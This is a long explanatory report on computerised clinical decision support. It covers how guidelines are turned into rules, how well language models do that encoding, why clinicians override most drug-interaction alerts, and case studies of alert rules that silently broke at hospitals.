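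| Who is exempt? | Nobody | Frail patients, and those who started their first drug last month |
| What does "consider" mean on the screen? | An alert that interrupts the doctor | A line in the patient's summary |

With two options for each decision, this one phrase could become 128 different rules. The choices have large effects. Many doctors aim for about 7%, but a standard American quality measure counts control as poor only above 9%, or if the patient has no result for the year. A patient at 7.8% would trigger a rule set at 7% but not one set at 9%, even though neither encoder had misread the guideline.

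Guidelines contain many phrases that must be defined before a computer can apply them. A guideline on opioids for chronic pain stated that "long-acting agents are effective for continuous, chronic pain". *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* reports that the team encoding it had to define which drugs were long-acting and what counted as continuous, chronic pain. The team worked with the director and a specialist nurse of a pain clinic, and recorded the definitions in a separate document in plain but very specific English.

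People have trouble with vague advice too. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. But some vagueness is deliberate, because guideline writers use weak wording when the evidence is weak. *Evidence-informed language* notes that they disagree on how often such wording should lead to action. An encoder who turns "consider" into an alert at 7% removes that uncertainty from the recommendation.

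The people who wrote a text are best placed to resolve its ambiguities. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* (von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten German national quality indicators were encoded with help from the people who wrote them. The limit on the volume of each ventilator breath, originally "≤6-7 mL/kg", became 6 mL/kg. "Severe lung failure" became an oxygenation index below 100, and a check once per shift became one in each of three fixed eight-hour periods.

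The first drafts contained many errors in logic and medical concepts. To find them, the team wrote each indicator as a sentence that doctors and programmers could both read, using only medical concepts, numbers and words such as AND and NOT. Later, a data specialist who had not seen the original indicators translated the finished code back into such sentences, and nine clinicians from six university hospitals compared the two versions. This is a strong check, but it can miss small differences. The early version of one nutrition indicator covers patients with a body mass index up to and including 30, while the approved version excludes patients at exactly 30.

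### Different people, different rules

If one phrase allows so many readings, we would expect two people who encode the same guideline to produce different rules, and several studies have found that they do. The GLIF team had two people from different sites encode each of four guidelines, and *The Guideline Interchange Format* reports "substantial variability" between the results. Altammami and colleagues cite a French comparison from 2003 in which two methods produced 104 and 98 rules from the same hypertension guideline, with only 37% of the logic identical.

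*Representing narrative evidence as clinical evidence logic statements* (Lacson, Eskian and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed numbers. Four doctors and a senior medical student, none with experience of this work, turned advice on when to order scans into if-then statements, which the researchers compared with reference versions by two experts. Of 261 rules from six guidelines, only 20 (8%) matched the reference completely. After two training sessions of two hours each, the five encoded the same rules again, and 63 (24%) matched.

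The encoders did much better on the individual phrases that make up a rule, getting 62% right before training and 74% afterwards. But a rule had between eight and nine phrases on average, and one wrong phrase was enough to prevent a match. If errors fell at random, 74% accuracy per phrase would make only about 8% of rules fully correct (0.74 to the power of 8.5). The actual figure was three times as high, so the errors must have clustered in certain rules. Results also varied widely by guideline. After training, the encoder of the pulmonary embolism guideline matched 12 of 14 rules, while the two encoders of the shoulder pain guideline matched 4 of 76.

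An exact match is a strict test, because two different statements can have the same effect. Lacson and colleagues therefore asked two experienced clinicians to compare 40 of the statements with the original text. The clinicians found that 18 kept its clinical intent, made up of 15 of the 20 from tables or flowcharts but only 3 of the 20 from ordinary prose. Some of the improvement after training may be due to practice, since the encoders saw the same rules twice and the study had no comparison group.

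In one error, an encoder excluded patients whose headache was "posttraumatic", while the reference excluded only those with a head injury in the past four weeks. In another, an encoder added a requirement that patients with neck pain have an insurance claim for physical therapy in the past 60 days. The clinicians thought this kept the guideline's intent, but a hospital could not run the rule without billing data from insurers.

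Formal encoding can also expose gaps in a guideline, which the person encoding it must leave open or fill with an invented recommendation. Altammami and colleagues cite a French analysis which found that traditional guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretically possible patient profiles, but 55% of patients. Other projects used automatic checks to find contradictory recommendations, dead ends and overlapping drug schedules that human reviewers had missed.

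### Ageing and upkeep

Even an accurate encoding starts going out of date immediately. A traditional guideline takes 18 to 24 months to develop, according to Altammami and colleagues, so some of its evidence may be two years old when it is published. Manual encoding then adds months. Revisions can follow within a few years. For example, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a lung cancer guideline in March 2019 and updated it in March 2024. A new edition may leave most recommendations unchanged, but someone still has to check which rules it affects and keep up with changes to drug and test codes.

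Few studies estimate what this work costs. *Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules* (Jing, Min and colleagues, 2023) describes writing and updating rules as slow and expensive for both large institutions and small practices. Zhou and colleagues note that a revision could take weeks or months to reach doctors when programmers had written the rules directly into the EHR's code. *PathWISE* (2026) mentions one European project that needed experts to help write 296 rules. Altammami and colleagues found almost no evidence on cost-effectiveness and no study that had tested automation inside a working guideline programme.

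Better tools can reduce the labour. One system from Vienna reuses the logic of every unchanged passage in a new edition of a guideline, so people re-encode only the rest. Language models may help find the passages that need attention. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, one model searched 28 cancer guidelines for errors, a second model checked its findings, and researchers then verified every remaining finding by hand.

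### Shared rules or local ones

The main argument for shared rules is that they avoid this duplicated work. If every hospital encodes the same guideline separately, each one pays for the work and makes its own mistakes. The German team had found that hospitals' software interpreted the intensive care indicators slightly differently, which made comparisons between hospitals meaningless. With an official version, its authors settle each ambiguity once, and a correction can reach every hospital.

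In practice, hospitals have shared few rules. Jing and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found hardly any reuse, even though many of the projects had built formal vocabularies that could have supported it. Hospitals differ in what they record, which drugs they stock and who responds to a reminder, so a rule from elsewhere rarely works unchanged. Sharing also adds risk, because an error in a shared rule reaches every hospital that uses it at once.

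Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different parts of the rule. Definitions and thresholds follow from the medicine, so hospitals have little reason to define "severe lung failure" differently. Codes, queries and the form of the alert depend on the site. Shared standards can therefore prevent many specification gaps, but they can't prevent input parsing failures, which each hospital has to test for on its own data. Altammami and colleagues describe an asthma system that uses a similar division, keeping the core guideline in one layer and local changes in another so that staff can update either separately.

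### Language models as encoders

Since 2025 researchers have used language models to encode guidelines. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text of NICE's guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer in a logic programming language. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original text, with the help of a version in restricted English.

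The clinicians judged most of the pancreatic rules correct, but only about 55% of the lung cancer rules. When the model wrote the lung rules in one step, 58% were correct, which is not a significant difference. All the worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guideline, which probably explains part of the gap. The closest human comparison is Lacson and colleagues' study, in which 18 of 40 encoded statements (45%) kept the original intent. The comparison is loose because those encoders were beginners working on other guidelines, but it gives no reason to think the model did worse than a doctor new to encoding.

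Omissions were the most common error, and the model rarely invented content. It left out the word "urgent", for example, which could matter a great deal in a guideline about suspected cancer. It also wrote that a patient needed surveillance without saying for what. Where the guideline advised a scan before draining the bile duct, the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because the rule still looks sensible.

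Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases, with the model extracting the facts from each case. About 89% of the system's recommendations were right, but it made only 77% of those it should have. Most errors came from missing or extra patient facts, not from the rules. The system missed the same recommendation in at least seven cases, so the errors were not random. The logic language adds to the risk because it treats any fact absent from the record as false, so a symptom that nobody wrote down counts as one the patient does not have.

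Other projects rely more on automatic checks. *MedGuideX* (2026) has a model convert each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short program. Software tests whether the program runs and whether it matches the tree. These tests catch programming mistakes but not misreadings of the guideline, because a program that matches an incorrect tree still passes.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped to write the rules used in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited the code, tested it on examples from the guidelines and reviewed it themselves before the evaluation. They don't report how many errors they removed, so the study can't show how well these models encode guidelines. On lung cancer cases, the finished rules picked the same treatment pathway as the clinicians' plans 79.9% of the time. Small language models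 that received the same facts and the guideline's own entry criteria matched the clinicians' plans at most 59.5% of the time, and prompting them to reason step by step did not help. Larger models might narrow that gap.

The rules' advantage depended on good input. Agreement with the clinicians was 67.0% when a small model extracted everything from the patient's record into fixed fields. With the same rules, agreement fell to 24.7% when the model instead supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the cancer's stage.

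## Drug alerts and why clinicians override most of them, 1990s to 2026

A drug-interaction rule avoids much of the trouble that vague guidelines cause. It needs only the names of the drugs, which the hospital's computer already has, so nobody has to define a term like "poor control". Hospitals began to move prescribing from paper to computers in the 1990s. Interaction checks became the most widely used kind of clinical decision support, but clinicians dismiss most of the warnings.

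### From order to alert

The check starts when a prescriber selects a drug. The software pairs it with every drug on the patient's active medication list and looks up each pair in a table of known interactions. Adding an eleventh drug for a patient who already takes ten therefore requires ten look-ups. If a pair is in the table, its severity grade determines what the prescriber sees.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the version used in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. That version had about 5,000 rules in three levels. Level 1 alerts were for life-threatening interactions, and the prescriber had to give up one of the drugs. Level 2 alerts were for interactions likely to cause serious injury, and the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a short list. Level 3 alerts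 gave information without interrupting the prescriber.

Many hospitals buy the table from a company. A commercial table has to serve every kind of hospital, and the company has more to fear from omitting an interaction, which could injure a patient, than from including a doubtful one, which delays a doctor by a few seconds. The Harvard hospitals had spent years pruning theirs. In 2015 one of them, Brigham and Women's, moved to a commercial record system and a commercial table with little customisation. Interaction alerts that interrupted the prescriber rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 drug orders.

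The conditions for applying a drug interaction table matter as much as its contents. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) studied the most serious class of alert at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The software compared each new order with all the patient's orders from seven days before to seven days after, whether or not the patient would take both drugs at once. Half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners, and doctors usually explained that they were replacing one with the other. The rule had a specification gap because the hospital wanted to catch patients on both drugs, but the rule covered patients with orders for both in the same fortnight.

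Almost a third of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram. The software did not use the patient's QT measurement, so it issued alerts even for patients whose hearts were fine or whose doctors were already monitoring them.

### Override rates and their denominators

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The newest pooled estimate for drug interaction alerts alone is 79.8%, from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). An early study that Slight and colleagues cite, with data from late 2000, found an override rate of 89.4% for high-severity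 interactions. Override rates have not obviously fallen since then, despite a quarter of a century of complaints.

These percentages come from very different sets of alerts. In the Harvard practices, prescribers overrode 60.2% of 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, after experts had removed many of the weaker ones. In Leuven, they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts over two years, with roughly one such alert per 110 prescriptions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 inpatient alerts in 2020, with about one alert per 13 orders.

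Clinicians sometimes override allergy alerts at even higher rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

The override rate also depends on how researchers count alerts. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, started with 1,449 alerts in the log of a Japanese hospital. Many were repeats that occurred when a doctor cancelled and re-entered an order or when the same patient came back. After the team merged these, 170 alerts remained, and doctors had overridden 65.3% of them.

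A research group in Seoul had reported an override rate of 61.9% from its hospital's logs. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) then read the charts from the emergency department and also counted it as an override when a doctor dropped an order but placed it again within 48 hours. The rate rose to 92.9%. Part of the increase is due to other differences, since the second study chose alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its supplier of rules, but many alerts that appeared in the log as accepted had clearly been overridden.

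### Bad alerts or careless doctors?

Override rates alone don't show whether doctors are ignoring safety warnings they should heed, so researchers take a sample of overrides and judge whether each one was appropriate. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides and judged 338 of them, or 68.2%, appropriate.

Among prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the team selected the 62 with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. The 68.2% describes only these heaviest overriders, and the figure for everyone else may well be higher. The reviewers also judged most of the drug pairs before anyone read the patient's chart. They counted sildenafil (Viagra) with the prostate drug tamsulosin as inappropriate, whatever the doctor knew about the patient, because the combination can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

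The team then read the charts for the 338 acceptable overrides and found that the prescriber had taken the steps needed to make the combination safe in 214 of them. Where the stated reason was "will monitor as recommended", the prescriber had ordered the test in time in only 43 of 121 cases. Of all 496 overrides, 43% were both acceptable in principle and properly followed up, well below the 68.2% judged acceptable before follow-up was checked.

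Other reviewers might have given a different figure. The review by Poly and colleagues lists another study of outpatient alerts from the same three years, with the same override rate of 60.2% for interactions, so it almost certainly drew on the same records. Its reviewers judged 12% of those overrides appropriate. Across all the studies in the review, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so most of this spread must come from differences in the alerts and the criteria rather than careless reviewing.

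The share of appropriate overrides is also a poor measure of doctors' judgement when few alerts are relevant, because it then mostly reflects the quality of the alerts. In Seoul, Park and colleagues found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the 382, but they overrode 15 of the 28 relevant ones. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 93% of the time.

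According to the trade publication EHRIntelligence, doctors at Brigham and Women's overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides to be appropriate. Across these alerts and a related set, they also found five cases in which drugs harmed patients, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

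The Leuven data allow a more direct test of whether doctors can pick out the alerts that matter, because hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and contacted the doctor if they disagreed. They advised a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the alerts were useless. Their objections were far from evenly spread, however:

| Drug pair | Alerts | Overridden by prescribers | Reviewed overrides in which pharmacists advised a change |
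|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (a blood thinner) with another blood thinner | 16,859 | 92.4% | 1.1% of 7,216 |
| Heart rhythm drug with another drug that lengthens the QT interval | 6,547 | 80.6% | 3.2% of 2,283 |
| Certain statins with certain macrolide antibiotics | 1,287 | 86.6% | 12.6% of 477 |
| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) with a carbapenem antibiotic | 280 | 88.9% | 15.9% of 63 |
| Drug with another that speeds its breakdown by the liver enzyme CYP3A4 | 342 | 92.4% | 17.8% of 107 |

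Doctors overrode the first and last pairs at exactly the same rate, although pharmacists objected to the last about 16 times as often as to the first. A high override rate is therefore good evidence that a hospital has too many bad alerts, but it doesn't show which alerts are bad or whether doctors are filtering them well.

Overrides can also do harm. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, examined more than 16,000 alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96%, reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate, and there were 5.1 adverse drug events per 100 overrides. That rate is high enough to take seriously, although some of those patients would presumably have had the same trouble if the doctor had heeded the alert and chosen another drug.

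### Testing alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, the idea that people who see too many useless warnings stop paying attention even to the useful ones. A high override rate alone can't prove this, since an attentive doctor would also dismiss a useless alert.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through at once, or they may get used to an alert over time, as people do with a ticking clock. They tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering drug alerts and reminders about care such as vaccinations.

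The evidence suggested that clinicians rejected reminders because of overload rather than because they had grown used to them. A clinician's likelihood of accepting any one reminder fell by 30% for each extra reminder per visit, so a typical rate of 20% would drop to 14%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, which suggests that the number of alerts mattered more than the amount of work. If clinicians were simply getting used to reminders, acceptance of six newly introduced ones should have declined over the following months, but it did not.

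This study was observational, and clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload theory well. The study also provided little evidence about drug alerts themselves, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and that rate could hardly fall further.

Brigham and Women's came closer to an experiment. After its 2015 switch, acceptance of interaction alerts fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Weaker alerts explain some of the drop, but acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. Acceptance of the alert for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. In March 2016 the hospital turned off the least severe alerts, halving the number shown. Acceptance then rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle group. A larger recovery would be expected if fatigue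 were the main cause.

Fatigue therefore looks real but modest. Other differences between the new system and the old one probably mattered more. The new system displayed alerts when the doctor signed the orders, after most of the work was done, whereas the old one displayed them as soon as the doctor picked the drug. The new system also let doctors dismiss a whole batch with one click. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) also complained about timing, such as alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on those alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that researchers still have no consistent way to measure alert fatigue.

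### Tiers, patient facts and passwords

The easiest remedy is to make serious alerts look and behave differently from minor ones. The old Brigham system originally interrupted doctors in the same way for all three severity levels of drug interaction. After the hospital introduced tiered alerts, acceptance of level 2 alerts rose from 10% to 29%. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports even larger differences between tiers at a specialist hospital, where mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. Staff assigned the tiers partly by how serious the problem was, so the display may not account for all of the difference. Still, only 517 of 52,146 reminders had any effect, so moving an alert to that tier is close to deleting it.

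Another remedy is to add facts about the patient to the rule's conditions. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in one customised system were correct in content but many were irrelevant to the patient, a problem that such conditions should address. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) reports a University of Michigan trial of alerts that checked the dose of a blood thinner against the patient's kidney function, other drugs and reason for treatment. Prescribers changed the prescription in 83 of 243 cases (34.2%). Every prescriber saw some version of the alert, so the trial had no comparison group without alerts.

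The extra conditions created more ways for the rules to fail. In 16 of the 243 cases, the alert was false because part of the order was in free text. A doctor might select a tablet strength from a menu and then type "take a half-tablet twice daily", and the software would read only the strength. A simpler rule that ignored the dose would have avoided this input parsing failure.

Some alerts depend on a patient's genes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers and found that prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361, or 63%. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. They evidently treated the patient's history as better evidence than the gene test. Adding a condition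 for earlier use to the alert rule might have removed most of the overrides, although a patient who was unharmed by one course is not necessarily safe on the next.

The best evidence for tailoring comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to alerts for high-risk drug combinations only. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses fell by 12% after adjustment for other differences. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff monitored them better when a risky combination was unavoidable. Four of the nine units had used no interaction alerts before, so the trial partly compared tailored alerts with none. Using more patient details does not always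 help either, and in the Zurich work on potassium it barely improved the predictions.

Hospitals have also tried to make overriding more laborious by requiring a reason, but the reasons are often worthless. At six American veterans' hospitals that required one for critical interactions, 53% of the entries read "no reason provided". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that prescribers often promised a later action, such as a blood test, which they then had to remember to order separately. They recommended letting prescribers take that action from within the alert. In many other entries, prescribers said the alert was wrong. Reading these comments can help a hospital find broken rules.

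The Japanese hospital went further by requiring doctors to contact a pharmacist for a password, changed daily, before they could override an alert for a contraindicated combination. Doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts, and the password requirement rules out absent-minded clicking as the reason. Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded harm from the combinations up to 28 months later, but with only 111 cases, a true harm rate of nearly 3% could still have produced none. The doctors cancelled the other 59 orders, including some for dangerous combinations, such as the sedative triazolam with an antifungal drug that interacts with it.

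### The hard stop in Philadelphia

One way to keep doctors from overriding alerts too easily is to block overrides. A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 tried something close to this for the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the hospitals. The ethics board at first rejected the study because the alert's benefit seemed so obvious that withholding it from a control group would be wrong.

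The team randomised 1,981 clinicians. In the intervention group, the software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals. Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

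The ethics board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the intervention group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

That is about one delay for every 50 alerts. Whether the block was worth those delays depends on how many bleeds it prevented, which a count of reorders within ten minutes doesn't measure. The trial does show that a rule can correctly flag a drug interaction and still be wrong to block the combination for a particular patient. Some people with HIV, for instance, need both drugs, and about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received the combination even after the trial. Doctors can override an ordinary alert in such cases,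 but a block delays treatment unless there is a quick way around it. Chatbot developers call this kind of error over-refusal. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

The Harvard practices, by contrast, used full hard stops for years on their level 1 interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of these alerts because the software gave them no other option, so the figure doesn't show that every block was right. Hard stops are easiest to defend for a short list of combinations that almost no patient needs, and even warfarin with this antibiotic did not quite meet that standard.

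### Evidence that decision support helps

Despite these problems, decision support can improve care. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled controlled trials of many kinds of system. It covered 108 studies with 1,203,053 patients, according to a summary by SPS, a British health service body that advises on medicines. Most systems produced small to moderate improvements in the care they targeted, such as whether patients received a recommended test or treatment. In the studies that also measured patients' health, the changes were small.

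This is much better evidence than a count of overrides, because the trials compared care with and without the software. But it covers far more than interaction alerts, and an average over such varied systems is a poor guide to any one of them. There is less direct evidence on interaction alerts. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed patient outcomes.

Alerts that doctors usually override can still be worth having if the few they accept prevent serious harm and the rest are only a small burden. In Leuven, doctors overrode 88.2% of alerts and initially accepted 4,521. When pharmacists took a second look, they found 88 overrides in which the patient really was on two blood thinners, and doctors followed the pharmacists' advice every time. Van De Sijpe and colleagues also surveyed the hospital's doctors. Only about one in ten replied, but 88% of those found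 the alerts at least moderately useful, and nearly half had changed a prescription because of one in the previous three months. Fifty-six respondents named the blood thinner warning the least useful alert, and 53 named it the most useful.

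## When the rules themselves broke, 2009 to 2025

Most alerts that doctors override appear when their designers meant them to, even if the design is poor. Other alerts do not work as designed, and for a long time hardly anyone studied these malfunctions. Wright and colleagues looked for published reports of them for their 2016 paper and found two, both more than 20 years old. Their work began with a reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital that failed during a demonstration.

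### The amiodarone reminder

Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms. It commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive, so the hospital wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The hospital's internally developed outpatient record system displayed a reminder to order the test if the patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no TSH result from the past year. The software identified the drug by an internal code, 40.

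In November 2009 that code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The rule kept working for patients who already took amiodarone, because their records still had code 40. It missed patients who started the drug later and had code 7099, but none of them was due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect until late 2010. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code took their place.

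Suppose a clinic always has 100 patients who have taken amiodarone for at least a year, and each year a quarter of them stop and the same number of new patients reach the one-year mark. The rule would still cover all 100 a year after the code change, 75 after two years and about 56 after three. Anyone who noticed the decline could easily have attributed it to changes in prescribing.

In February 2013 Adam Wright, the paper's lead author, picked this reminder as an example while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products. It failed to appear for several test patients who met both of its conditions. Staff traced the problem to the code and corrected the rule the next day. The daily count of reminders then jumped because the rule now covered both codes.

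To estimate how many reminders had gone missing, the team fitted a linear model to the days outside the malfunction. It had roughly this form:

expected reminders per day = a + b × date + c × weekend

The b term allows for the growth in alerts over the years, and the c term for the drop at weekends, when few clinics are open. The model predicted 33,293 reminders for the period of the malfunction, but the log contained only 23,519 displayed reminders, so 9,774 were missing, or 29% of the expected number.

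That figure is based on the assumption that the count would have kept growing linearly. It also overstates the number of patients, since the same reminder can appear many times for one person. A missing reminder did not necessarily cause a doctor to skip a test, because some doctors would have ordered the test anyway and others would have ignored the reminder.

This is a clear case of staleness. The rule was right when it was written, and a careful person checking charts by hand for code 40 would have missed the same patients. Wright and colleagues point out that changes to codes often come from analysts who work on other parts of the record system. Unless those analysts tell the people who maintain the rules, nobody can see the problem.

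### Three more faults at the same hospital

The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked through the graphs by eye. The one that stood out was a reminder for children aged 23 to 29 months with no lead test result from the past six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing for children. The reminder's count dropped abruptly in 2009 and then went to zero, and it came back just as abruptly in 2011. The matching reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds carried on as normal.

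The cause was hard to find. Staff had to record every rule change in a separate database, but it showed no change to this rule since 2006. The record system also kept an automatic log that few people knew about. The log did show changes, but a bug made it impossible to work out their order or dates. The team finally retrieved backup tapes from before and after the failure and compared the two versions of the rule.

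Somebody had added two conditions, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated an empty condition as false, and every condition had to be true, so the reminder could never appear. Someone later removed both conditions, also without recording the change. Most likely, an engineer meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake, in which case any testing would have focused on the other rule. Based on the same kind of linear model, an estimated 176,708 reminders were lost over 850 days, or about 208 a day. The number of children affected was much smaller, because the software regenerated the reminder whenever a new user opened the chart.

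A software upgrade caused the opposite problem. Programmers had tidied the code that processed reminders, adding a command to stop variables in one routine from clashing with variables of the same name in another. They expected no change in what doctors saw. The rules were all correct, but the software displayed reminders for patients they did not apply to, often several times over. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. During the malfunction the software displayed 1,240,017 reminders, compared with the 380,835 that the model predicted. Users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the fault within a few days.

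The last case involved a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. To make the rule easier to maintain, its developers had used an external service that sorted drugs into classes instead of listing every antiplatelet drug in the rule. After the service's server restarted, a database fault caused it to return no drugs for the antiplatelet classes. The reminder then appeared for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already on aspirin. In 19 days the software displayed it 94,343 times, instead of the expected 24,751. Users reported this almost immediately too, but the teams involved had trouble finding the cause.

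In both the amiodarone and antiplatelet faults, the software failed to recognise a drug that the patient was taking. Such an error silences an alert if the rule requires the drug to be present, and triggers it if the rule requires the drug to be absent. Changes to laboratory codes can cause the same kind of error. Wright and colleagues (2018) give the example of a hospital laboratory that moved to a newer thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". A reminder to order the test then appeared for patients who had just had it.

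A designer who wants a system to fail closed can't tell the software to treat every missing fact as false, because "false" produces a warning in one rule and no warning in another. Someone has to choose the default value separately for each condition.

### Sixty-eight malfunctions

Four cases from one hospital with in-house software might not be typical. For the 2018 study, Wright and colleagues collected cases more widely. They carried out 92 interviews at five health care organisations, invited reports through professional mailing lists, examined daily alert counts from four organisations and read override comments from a single site. They found 82 cases and dropped 14 that lacked detail or had little to do with decision support. The remaining 68 came from 14 sites, most of which used commercial record systems.

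They sorted the cases by cause, effect, when they began and how people discovered them. The last column below is a matter of judgement, because they did not use the categories of specification gap, input parsing failure and staleness.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Closest failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build error | 14 | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia reminder | Specification gap, on a broad reading |
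| Conceptualisation error | 11 | An expert leaves one family of heparins out of a rule meant for all of them | Specification gap |
| New code, concept or term | 10 | The rule's list lacks a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine | Staleness |
| Defect in the EHR software | 10 | A routine for importing rules scrambles diagnosis codes | None |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with a finished package | None |
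| New value | 6 | The system starts storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds | Staleness or parsing |
| External service | 4 | A drug classification service answers "false" to everything | None, or parsing |
| Mismatched alert text | 3 | The text describes narrower criteria than the rule applies | None |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Nobody turns on the flu vaccine reminder because the person responsible is on leave | None |
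| Shared component | 1 | A correction to a list of heart disease codes breaks another rule that uses it | None |

Conceptualisation errors, new codes and new values fit the three types fairly well and account for 27 of the 68 cases (40%). Counting the 14 build errors as specification gaps would bring the total to 41, but they fit less well. For example, the written design of the chlamydia reminder excluded ten-year-olds, but the analyst entered the wrong age. A clearer specification would not have prevented this mistake, though comparing the finished rule with the design would have revealed it. The 27 cases are therefore a more accurate guide to how much a hospital could gain from better specifications, and even they include 16 in which the specification was fine until something else changed.

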